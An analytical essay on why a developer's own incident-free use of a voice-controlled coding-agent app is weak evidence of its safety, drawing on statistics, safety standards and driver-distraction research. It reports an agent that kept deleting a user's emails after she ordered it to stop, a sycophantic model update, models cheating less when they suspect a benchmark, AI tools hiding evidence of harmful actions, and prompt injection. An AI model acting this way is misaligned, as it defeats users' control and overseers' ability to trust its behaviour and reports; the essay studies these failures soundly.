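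The MeasuringU result is more convincing than its small samples suggest, because the likely bias would raise the correlation between how often a problem occurs and how severe it is rated. In every test, one of the people rating severity had also run the sessions, and could easily have rated a problem as more serious because he had seen it often. For the test with the highest correlation, the firm sent the list of problems to an outside expert, and the correlation dropped from 0.47 to 0.21.

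The first few users find the frequent problems, whether or not those are serious. "Severe" in these studies usually means that someone couldn't finish a task, which is much less serious than a collision. Nothing in this research suggests that users would find a fault that could cause a crash any sooner than other faults that occur as often.

### The replies that went silent

An early fault in DashVox is the kind a builder can find by driving with the app. According to the release notes, a spoken direction from a navigation app such as Google Maps interrupted DashVox's audio and left its speech function stuck. DashVox then read nothing aloud for the rest of the drive, even if the driver asked it to repeat the last reply.

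The notes don't record who found this failure, but a commuter who uses navigation would probably have noticed it within days. If it happened on one trip in four, the commuter would have a 94% chance of seeing it at least once in ten trips. A developer testing at his desk might never see it, since he has little reason to run Google Maps there.

The new version detects the interruption and restarts the speech. It also plays a sound when a message has gone through, so the driver doesn't have to check the screen. A new row at the top of the CarPlay chat screen shows the latest reply as text, which is "a glanceable backup for when audio is interrupted", according to the notes. Tapping the row plays the reply again.

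One drive with Google Maps would show whether the repair works, but almost nothing about how the new row affects crash risk. The row may lower the risk if drivers used to pick up the phone to find out why the app had gone quiet. It may also raise the risk, because the text is there even when the speech works, and a driver who reads it for two seconds at 65 mph travels about 190 feet. Regulators try to limit the text on drivers' screens for this reason. The confirmation sound probably reduces glances, so the release contains two changes that may have opposite effects on crash risk. A year of commuting without a crash would barely help to tell those effects apart.

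Nielsen and Landauer observe that changing a design often introduces new usability problems, so the hours before the row appeared provide no evidence about it. By 19 June 2026, less than three weeks after its launch, DashVox had also gained a new chat view for agent sessions, a queue for commands sent while an agent is busy, and support for any company's language model. The notes for that version list many interface fixes, but none about the driver's attention.

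### When testers feel that something is off

Personal use can also reveal a problem that no formal test was designed to detect. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

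OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI's own experts also spent time talking to it, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test, and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began returning users to the previous version.

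None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, so the A/B test partly rewarded the same behaviour as the training. A builder who judges his app by how much he enjoys using it can miss sycophancy for a similar reason.

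The episode is good evidence that hands-on use can notice something nobody has written a test for. It is weaker evidence that impressions should overrule measurements, because OpenAI doesn't report how often its experts had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. The experts hadn't identified the problem, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. They were also experienced model designers, and the fault appeared in ordinary conversation. They would probably have missed rarer behaviour, which could still have affected many people after the release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a fault that affected one user in 100,000 would reach 5,000 people.

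OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on such qualitative signals even when A/B results look good. A lone builder can similarly write down each moment of unease when it happens and design a test for it before release.

Staff use can also miss a fault, as it did with Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug caused the software to keep clearing it on every turn after that, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Reports from users eventually led Anthropic to the cause.

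The bug affected only sessions that someone had left and resumed, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. Resuming a session like this was a corner case for Anthropic's staff, but it could be routine for a commuter who gives an agent a job on the way to work and follows it up on the way home. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version. A solo developer should also use the version he releases, since he may otherwise spend weeks driving with a development build that nobody else will ever run.

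Anthropic released another change, an instruction to keep answers short, after several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one measure. Personal use is almost useless for finding a drop that small. If it meant that an agent completed 77 tasks in 100 instead of 80, a tester would need to run about 2,900 tasks with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

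Ordinary use is also valuable because recent models often voice suspicion that they are being tested, and some behave differently when they do. In a quick experiment that peralice (2026) calls very tentative in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it compared did worse in safety evaluations than in similar real situations.

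A builder's real requests can therefore be useful after the drive. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write a replacement. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. A builder could save his spoken requests and replay them whenever he switches models, but he would also have to restore the files as they were when he made each request, because an agent's actions depend on what it finds on the computer.

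### Provoking faults on purpose

Williams and colleagues still consider difficult, artificial tests crucial for situations that rarely arise in ordinary use. A builder can apply the same idea by deliberately creating difficult situations instead of waiting for them to occur.

A fault often occurs only when a trigger, such as a lost connection, is followed by a mistake in how the app handles it. Suppose the connection drops during a command on one trip in 200, and the app mishandles one drop in ten, perhaps by sending the command twice. The fault then occurs on one trip in 2,000, and a year of commuting has an 18% chance of revealing it. If the builder sits in a parked car and cuts the connection during 20 commands, his chance of finding the fault is 88%. He would need about 4,200 trips, or more than ten years of commuting, to have the same chance.

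The watch version of DashVox had a fault of this kind. When the Bluetooth link to the phone dropped briefly, for example in a moving car, the watch immediately prompted the user to reopen the app, even though the phone was fine. Switching Bluetooth off and on a few times would probably have exposed the fault in minutes. The watch now waits up to 30 seconds before it reports a problem. A tester could check this with interruptions of five, 29, 31 and 60 seconds at different points in a conversation, and should also check what happens to a command dictated during the wait.

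Misheard commands are even easier to provoke, because the builder can type the wrong words himself. He could change "don't delete the old tests" to "delete the old tests", send it to an agent on a disposable copy of his computer, and see whether the agent asks before it acts. A script could try thousands of such errors overnight. To test the command queue, he can make the first job fail and check whether the agent still carries out the next one, which may depend on the first succeeding.

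These tests measure how the app handles problems, so the builder still needs records of ordinary driving to estimate how often those problems occur. He can also test only the problems he thinks of. Few people would think to test a spoken direction from Google Maps before it caused a fault on a drive, but anyone who has seen that fault can then try phone calls, alarms and music. He can run all these tests while parked. But to find out whether dictating a message slows his braking, he would need the car in front to stop suddenly while he was talking, and the safe place to arrange that is a driving simulator.

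## Whether later use resembles the builder's own

The second premise of the builder's inference is that other people will use the tool as he did. His clean record is evidence about their safety only if this is true. A tool's *conditions of use*, which engineers call its operational profile, are the mix of users, tasks, places and circumstances in which people use it. The failure rate depends on this mix as well as on the software, so a tool that is safe for its builder can be dangerous for a customer.

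Suppose a voice app turns a misheard phrase into a harmful command in one session in 100,000 when the car is quiet, and in one session in 1,000 when passengers are talking. The builder usually drives alone and has company in only 1% of his sessions. His failure rate is

0.99 × 1/100,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/50,000

With the same software, a parent who has children in the back for half her sessions has a failure rate of about one in 2,000, or 25 times the builder's.

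If no situation is more than k times as common in later use as it was in the test, the overall failure rate can be at most k times as high. Talking passengers were 50 times as common for the parent, so her failure rate could have been at most 50 times the builder's. This limit doesn't apply if later users meet a situation the builder never met.

### How the builder differs from his users

A builder learns his tool's quirks and avoids them, often without noticing. Within a fortnight he stops using the phrase that the speech recogniser gets wrong. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a similar gap in industrial records. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, triggered by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. The developers know the combination, but the operating records they give a customer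 usually leave out this mode because it doesn't seem relevant to normal use. If the customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even if the customer's inputs otherwise match the records.

The builder also drives a road he knows. He can predict where traffic slows, so he probably has more attention for the app than a driver in a strange city would. The tool may also depend, without his knowing, on something that road provides. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

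A lone builder can't represent every age and ability. Suppose the app dangerously distracts one driver in 20, perhaps because they are older, hear badly or have only just learned to drive. There is a 95% chance that the builder isn't one of them, and another year of commuting won't change that. He would need to test the app with 59 people chosen at random from his future users to have a 95% chance of including at least one such driver.

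Nobody is likely to attack a tool while only its builder uses it. After release, an agent that reads email or web pages will process text written by strangers, some of whom may hide instructions in it (prompt injection). A failure that rarely happens by accident may become common when someone tries to cause it. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that a malicious insider who knew how to switch on the maintenance mode could put the software out of action almost continuously. If each attempt at an attack independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts.

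### The toy inbox and the real one

OpenClaw is a personal agent that runs on its user's computer and takes instructions through a messaging app. Peter Steinberger, the independent developer who had earlier reported using Claude Code for two months without an incident, created it. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, tried OpenClaw for weeks on a small test inbox, where it worked well, and then ran it on her real inbox.

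Willison (2026) reproduces her account, posted on 23 February 2026. She had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting mail. One of its commands included a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not already on a keep list. Her screenshots show her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, telling it at 6:01 not to do that, and writing "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes. The agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

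According to Yue, her real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, in which an agent condenses a long conversation to fit the amount of text the model can handle at once, and the condensed version lost her instruction to wait. The screenshots confirm the deletions and the ignored messages, but not the cause. Her explanation is plausible because it accounts for why the agent behaved differently in the two inboxes.

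If Yue is right, her weeks of testing never exposed the agent to this failure, because the small test inbox never triggered compaction. Running the same test for longer would not have revealed the problem. She called her error a "rookie mistake" and said the agent's long success on the test inbox had made her overconfident. A copy of her real mailbox would have been a better test. Withholding permission to delete would have been safer still, because that protection doesn't depend on what survives compaction.

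IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent later told her she was right to be upset and promised that it wouldn't happen again. The promise is no evidence that it won't, since nothing in the exchange changed how compaction works. A builder who tries a coding agent on a small project, in short sessions, leaves the same gap in his testing.

### Why hours are not independent trials

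The rule of three assumes that one use has no effect on the next. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, software meets this assumption only if its chance of failure stays constant and it either returns to a fixed starting state after each use or produces output that depends only on the current input. Some protection systems in nuclear power plants meet these conditions. An agent that remembers a conversation does not, because each reply depends on what came before. Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything an operating system receives between start-up and shutdown as a single input. Counted that way, a week-long agent session with 200 messages is one trial.

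Trips by the same person also resemble one another. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, which is 0 if one person's trips are no more alike than trips by different people, and 1 if they all turn out the same way. As evidence about users in general, n trips by one person are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

trips by different people. If ρ is only 0.05, the builder's 400 trips are worth about 19, and the upper bound on the failure probability rises from 0.75% to about 15%. Even a million trips would be worth no more than 20.

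Tests of language models show how far repetition can overstate the evidence. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The questions came in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that might change the names or the order of the clauses but kept the same logic. Each model answered every question six times without tools.

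The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If its attempts had been independent, it would have answered the same question correctly on all four attempts 91.5% of the time. It actually did so 97.5% of the time, because most of its errors fell on a few questions that it got wrong every time. Repeating a question it had already answered correctly therefore revealed very little.

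Changing the question revealed more. With four attempts at each of the four questions in a family, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 right 92.4% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 got 93.4% of single attempts right, but got all 16 right only 73.7% of the time. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants (the intraclass correlation was between 0.09 and 0.20 for the top 12 models). In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while all 18 together made only 11 errors in 324 attempts at the other three questions.

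A builder who gives his commands in the same words every day mainly learns that those words work. He would learn more about how the tool handles other users' commands by trying 20 phrasings once each than by using one phrasing 20 times.

The percentages are not failure rates for everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had answered wrongly during development. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, which matters little for a voice app. On text-only families, the top nine models got all 16 attempts right between 83% and 97% of the time.

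### New versions and practised users

Schäbe and Braband (2015) write in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* that a component usually counts as a different component after a developer fixes bugs in it. How much of the old record still applies depends on what changed. A new chat screen probably doesn't affect how an app handles a lost connection, and a builder who can show that the two parts don't interact can keep his evidence about lost connections. Replacing the language model invalidates most of the evidence about what the agent does with a command.

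The builder may not choose when the model changes. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash after Kelly and colleagues had written their questions but before they ran the main tests. A developer who relied on the older model could have ended up with the newer one without changing any code. A model's settings can also affect its results. GPT-6.2 Astra's result fell from 92.4% to 74.3% when Kelly and colleagues set its reasoning effort to low, which a voice-app developer might do to get faster replies.

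Users also change while the software stays the same. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults appeared only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to type that fast. Schäbe and Braband estimate, very roughly, that the machines had given 50,000 treatments before the first incident. Part of that clean record may be due to operators not yet typing fast enough to trigger the fault. People who have used a voice app for six months will probably talk faster, queue more jobs and check fewer results than they did in their first week.

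### When safety standards accept past use

Engineers have formal rules for using a clean record as evidence. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. Both normally require a manufacturer to follow set procedures during development, but they also accept some existing components as *proven in use*.

A builder's memory of a month's commuting would not meet the minimum evidence requirements in the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023). These include recorded hours of use, a record of firmware revisions, proof that the earlier application is clearly comparable, and a formal system for collecting failure data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones. Schäbe and Braband add that the records must show when each unit was out of service.

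The version must also stay the same. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the compiled software and the processor must be identical, and IEC 61508 requires a long history of use, for example a year or more. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with machine learning, because developers want to keep retraining their models. If a model is updated every month, no single version accumulates a year of use.

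By the rule of three, a component must run for 3/λ hours without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that its rate of such failures is below λ per hour. For 70% confidence, 1.2/λ hours is enough.

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 1 is the least demanding. Each level covers a tenfold range of failure rates, and the number of hours depends on which end of the range an assessor uses. Ladkin and Littlewood use the highest rate that the level allows. The standard's table uses the lowest, as Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains. This may be because a single component should account for only a tenth of the permitted risk.

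| Requirement | Dangerous failure rate to rule out | Confidence | Clean hours | Years of driving at 400 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1, highest rate allowed | 1 in 100,000 hours | 95% | 300,000 | 750 |
| SIL 2, highest rate allowed | 1 in 1 million hours | 95% | 3 million | 7,500 |
| SIL 2, IEC 61508's own table | 1 in 10 million hours | 95% | 30 million | 75,000 |
| ISO 26262, same rate | 1 in 10 million hours | 70% | 12 million | 30,000 |

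Manufacturers can add up the hours of many units, although Analog Devices asks whether 1,000 units running for 1,000 hours each are equivalent to one unit running for a million hours. The 1,000 units cover a wider range of conditions, but they would miss a fault that appears only after 5,000 hours of continuous running.

Engineers disagree about how similar the earlier use must be. IEC 61508 requires conditions "the same as, or sufficiently close to" the new ones, in the wording quoted by Omron, a maker of industrial controls. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs must be identical. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, had already illustrated the danger of relying on dissimilar use with an invented temperature sensor. The maker has installed a hundred sensors over the past year, and together they have run for more than half a million hours without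 a failure. A customer then installs the same software, with new supporting chips, in a plant that reaches 500°C for a few hours every day.

The earlier plants reached that temperature only in emergencies, after which the operators shut them down and the software restarted. In the new plant, the software keeps running. The new chips produce more error signals in the heat, and the third time four arrive at once, the error log overflows and the software crashes. The sensor now fails about every two weeks, although its safety level allows only one failure in more than ten years. The maker fixes the fault, but Ladkin argues that the repaired version needs its own operating record.

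Something similar happened to the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. It reused guidance software from Ariane 4, and engineers had reduced testing because of the software's good record. Ariane 5's greater horizontal acceleration crashed both the main computer and the backup.

Most people can never show that later use is strictly identical to their own, and Ladkin and Littlewood admit that they don't know how anyone could show this for an operating system. As a more modest step, a builder can list the situations his users will meet that he has not, such as a large inbox or a car full of children, and test those separately.

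Even a complete proven-in-use argument would not address driver distraction. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers malfunctions in electronic systems installed in production vehicles, but a phone app can distract a driver even when it works as its developer intended.

### How risk grows with the number of users

Suppose later use does match the builder's, and the app fails dangerously in one session in 100,000. After 1,000 sessions, the builder has a 1% chance of having seen the failure. If people later start 100,000 sessions a day, they will have one failure a day on average. The chance of a week without one is less than 0.1%.

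The risk to each user is no higher than before. Someone who uses the app for 400 sessions a year has a 0.4% chance of encountering the failure, which may be acceptable if it loses a draft but not if it causes a collision. But the developer is now responsible for about 365 failures a year, and his own testing gave him almost no warning of them.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to forecast such failures from a much smaller test. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so a request that has produced only safe answers may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. Testers can estimate this chance, called the *elicitation probability*, by sampling many answers, or sometimes calculate it directly from the model's output probabilities. Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest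 elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability among many more requests.

The method converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and uses the ten highest scores in the test. These scores usually lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity, and the line can be extended to larger numbers of requests. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a chance of about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60.

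Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3 and 3.5 models. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

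A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast that rough is more useful than a clean test that gives no forecast. The method accounts for the number of requests but not for whether later use resembles the test, because Jones and colleagues assume that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution. They suggest using past requests or a small beta test to come closer to meeting that assumption, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt.

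In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated these probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model would take. They adjusted the model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely answer, but gave a harmful answer to 74% at least once in 10,000 samples. Harmless rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, although estimates from a whole set of requests still predicted the average and worst risk among new ones.

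This technique needs access to the model's internals, which a builder using a closed model through its maker's service doesn't have. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes another approach, training an agent so that a small set of tasks better predicts its worst case in deployment. A builder can apply the basic idea more simply by running each of his saved requests 50 times on a disposable copy of his computer. He then has a good chance of finding those that go wrong one time in 20, most of which he would miss by running each once.

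### Releasing in stages

Releasing the tool in stages, each slightly larger than the last, limits the harm from unforeseen failures. The rule of three gives a rough pace. After n clean sessions, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n, so another n/3 sessions should bring no more than one failure on average. If the builder starts from his own 400 sessions and increases the total by a third at each stage, he passes 100,000 after 20 stages. If he opens the app to 100,000 sessions at once, the same bound allows about 750 failures.

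Each stage should also add new users or conditions, such as older drivers, unfamiliar cities or longer agent sessions. Twenty stages with users like the builder would test the same conditions repeatedly. Early volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts who forgive faults and work around them, and attackers may ignore the tool until it is popular. Every major update needs a new set of stages, at least for the parts it affects.

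Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecasts after release so developers can see when the riskiest requests are getting closer to causing a failure. The developer then needs a way to stop the tool quickly. Yue could watch the deletions on her phone but had to run to another computer to stop them.

Staged release works less well for the attention hazard. Among a thousand commuters, an app that doubled the crash risk would cause about 23 extra crashes a year. To notice them, the developer would need to hear about the crashes and know how many to expect without the app. A driver who crashes may not connect the accident with the app, let alone report it to the developer.

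## Whether the builder would notice a failure

The builder's third premise is that he would have noticed and reported any failures. When he says that nothing happened in 400 trips, he means that he remembers nothing happening. If he notices only a fraction d of failures, n trips with no noticed failures give only as much evidence as dn trips in which he would have noticed every failure. The rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 3/n to 3/(dn). If he notices one failure in ten, the bound after 400 trips is 7.5% instead of 0.75%.

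A deleted directory is hard to miss, but a builder is less likely to notice a failure if he relies on the agent's spoken summary of what it did. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed 349 technical workers and collected cases in which AI tools had taken harmful actions and tried to hide the evidence, though it lacked the capacity to analyse them. A builder can protect himself by checking the command log and his files after the drive, but he has no similar record of what he failed to see on the road.

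### Why distraction hides itself

Suppose a child steps up to the kerb and waits for the car to pass while the builder is driving and dictating a bug report. An attentive driver would have seen the child and eased off the accelerator. The distracted builder doesn't see the child, so he doesn't know he missed anything. He would notice his lapse only if the child stepped into the road, which usually doesn't happen.

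Inattentional blindness is the failure to see something in plain view because attention is elsewhere. In the best-known demonstration, by Simons and Chabris in 1999, about half the people counting basketball passes in a film missed a person in a gorilla suit who walked through the scene. In a 2003 driving-simulator study by Strayer, Drews and Johnston, people who had talked on a hands-free phone later recognised far fewer of the billboards they had looked at than people who had only driven. So even if DashVox lets drivers keep their eyes on the road, as advertised in its listing, they can still miss what is on it.

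People usually notice when something draws their eyes away or occupies their hands, but not always when their attention has wandered, as the Psychonomic Society's *Smart phone, dumb driver* points out. A good voice app removes much of the visual and manual distraction but leaves the mental distraction, which a driver is most likely to miss.

This can make a memory of no problems worthless as evidence. Suppose a driver has one close call in every 100 trips and notices 80% of them. Over 400 trips he has four and remembers about three. Now suppose an app doubles his close calls but halves the share he notices. He has eight and still remembers about three. His memory would be the same with or without the app's effect, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the app cut the share he notices to 20%, he would remember only one or two close calls and might conclude the app had made him a safer driver.

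### What drivers feel and what instruments measure

Researchers can check how well drivers judge their own driving by measuring it and asking them how it went. In *Awareness of Performance Decrements Due to Distraction in Younger and Older Drivers*, Horrey, Lesch and Garabet did this with 40 people, who each drove a minivan on a half-mile test track. Half were aged 18 to 34 and half 55 to 82. Each person drove for three 15-minute blocks. In two of them, they also did mental arithmetic over a phone, once hand-held and once hands-free, adding each number they heard to the one before. A new number came every seven seconds. In the other block they only drove.

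The drivers had to stop quickly when a traffic light changed and adjust their speed to pass five large clocks at the right moment. After each block, they rated their own performance.

| | Driving only | Hand-held phone | Hands-free phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clocks passed at the right moment | 82% | 71% | 74% |
| Time to brake | 0.88 s | 0.96 s | 0.94 s |
| Failed to stop, or stopped past the line | 26% | 48% | 48% |

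Both phones made driving worse, and the hands-free phone was about as bad as the hand-held one. Horrey and colleagues then compared each driver's estimate of how much worse he had driven with the measured decline. If drivers judged themselves well, the two would rise together. The six correlations, one for each measure and phone, ranged from −0.38 to 0.16. Only the −0.38, for stopping errors with the hands-free phone, was statistically significant, and it means that the drivers who thought their driving had suffered least tended to be the ones whose driving had suffered most.

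That negative result could easily be luck, since six independent comparisons have a 26% chance of producing at least one "significant" result when there is nothing to find. The stopping measure is also crude, because the light changed only about three times in each block, so one mistake shifts a driver's score by a third. But the clock measure uses many more events, and its correlations were only 0.16 and 0.10. It is safer to conclude that a driver's impression was a poor indication of how badly the phone had affected him.

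Age and sex may matter. Older men judged their stopping errors with the hands-free phone well (a correlation of 0.71), while young men got them almost backwards (−0.91). Each group had only about ten people, so these figures are weak evidence about men in general. They suggest that some builders could be good judges of their own distraction, but a builder would have to measure it to find out whether he is one of them.

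### Texting by voice

The closest test to a voice app for messages is Yager (2013), *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Voice-to-Text Programs*, in which 43 people drove a closed course at 30 mph and pressed a button whenever a green light came on above the dashboard. Each person drove the course four times: once without texting, once typing on a phone, once using Apple's assistant Siri, and once using Vlingo, a voice app for Android phones. After each drive, they rated their own driving out of 100.

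| | No texting | Typing | Siri | Vlingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond to the light | 1.30 s | 2.51 s | 2.36 s | 2.32 s |
| Time looking at the road ahead | 62% | 45% | 48% | 43% |
| Drivers' rating of their own driving | 94.6 | 67.1 | 80.8 | 74.4 |

Drivers knew that texting made their driving worse, but they misjudged the difference between typing and speaking. They rated their driving almost 14 points higher with Siri than with typing, although neither their response times nor their glances at the road differed significantly between the two. With Siri, they took about a second longer to respond than when they only drove, which adds 47 feet at 30 mph.

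The drivers may have been partly right about speaking. Their speed varied most when they typed, and a test with 43 people is too small to rule out that Siri saved them half a second compared with typing. But most exchanges took longer by voice, so drivers spent longer in the slowed state. Reading "Subway" and answering "Okay, what time?" took 33 seconds by typing and 56 with either voice app.

Most of Yager's drivers had said before the test that voice apps were safer than typing, and using both while driving didn't change their minds. A builder also starts out believing that speaking is safer, since that belief is often why he built the app. His commute gives him less information than the test gave the drivers, because no light comes on to show him how slowly he responds.

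The phones were a decade older than today's, and drivers picked them up even to use the voice apps, so the response times don't carry over to an app that runs on a car's display. The gap between feeling and measurement has turned up again, however. In a later simulator study by Francesca Favaro, 32 drivers said they felt safer replying by voice, but they drove no better than when they typed, according to Mineta Transportation Institute's *Voice to Text, Is It Really Safer Than Manual Texting?*

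### Who thinks he can do two things at once

People who use a phone at the wheel also tend to overrate their ability to do so. Sanbonmatsu, Strayer and colleagues (2013), in *Who Multi-Tasks and Why?*, asked 310 students to rank their multitasking ability against other people's, from 0 (bottom) to 100 (top). The students then took a test in which they memorised letters while checking sums, and the researchers excluded 32 who got too many sums wrong. Of the 277 analysed, 193 put themselves above average and 54 below it.

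The students' opinions of their multitasking ability barely correlated with their test scores (r = 0.08). Those who used a phone more often while driving thought slightly better of their multitasking (r = 0.15) and scored slightly worse on the test (r = −0.15). The link between phone use and test scores disappeared once Sanbonmatsu and colleagues accounted for the students' confidence and personality. The test involved no driving, so it can't show which students were dangerous on the road.

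The finding about confidence matters more here. Someone who builds an app for running coding agents from a moving car probably believes that he can drive and run them at the same time, but the finding suggests that his belief is weak evidence of whether he can.

### When drivers' ratings follow the measurements

Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*. They tested Gemini Live, Google's spoken assistant, with recruited drivers on public roads and reported that the drivers' ratings generally matched the measured load. Two of the five researchers work at Google.

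The drivers had to press a switch whenever they felt a vibration. They missed 29% of the vibrations when they only followed a map on the screen, 43% to 45% when they talked on the phone or to Gemini, and 52% when they did a very hard memory and arithmetic task. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that each task took a lot of mental effort. The median was 4.5 for the hardest task and 1 for the others.

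The drivers recognised the task that overloaded them. But they gave the map and the conversation with Gemini the same median rating, although they missed about 50% more signals while talking. Medians on a five-point scale can hide small differences, and when the researchers asked about Gemini again at the end, the median answer was 2. Even so, a builder talking to his app could, like these drivers, miss more signals without feeling any extra effort.

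An average over many drivers is also a better measure than one person's opinion. If each driver's rating is off by about 20 points out of 100, some too high and some too low, the average of 24 drivers is typically off by only about four. A builder judging himself has no other ratings to offset his error. But averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares, such as the belief among Yager's drivers that speaking was much safer than typing.

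The recruited drivers had two other advantages over a builder judging his own app. They rated several tasks on the same day, including one hard enough to show them what overload felt like, and they received the same fee whatever they said.

### Developers who felt faster

Developers have misjudged AI tools even when they could have checked their judgement by timing their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI.

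Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

The programmers had reported the hours for each task themselves, so their own records showed the slowdown even though their general impression was that AI had sped them up. Notes made at the time are better evidence than an impression formed at the end, but these notes were informative only because the researchers had randomly chosen which tasks to do without AI.

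With only 16 programmers, the size of the slowdown was uncertain (the 95% interval ran from 2% to 39%). The result is also out of date for AI tools. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI (the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR calls this very weak evidence and thinks the true time savings are probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI.

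The later figures measure how good the tools are and don't show whether programmers have become better at judging them. In METR's early 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR suspects, but isn't sure, that its staff were more careful because they knew about the earlier trial. If so, a warning may help people judge themselves more accurately.

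All of this concerns speed, and someone who misjudges their speed can still be right about their safety. But speed should be easier to judge, because every task takes a measurable time, whereas a risky drive usually ends without an accident, just as a safe one does.

### Why rare events get too little weight

Even a builder who notices every failure may underestimate the rare ones. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev showed in 2004 that people treat rare events differently when they learn about them from experience. In one of their problems, people chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points.

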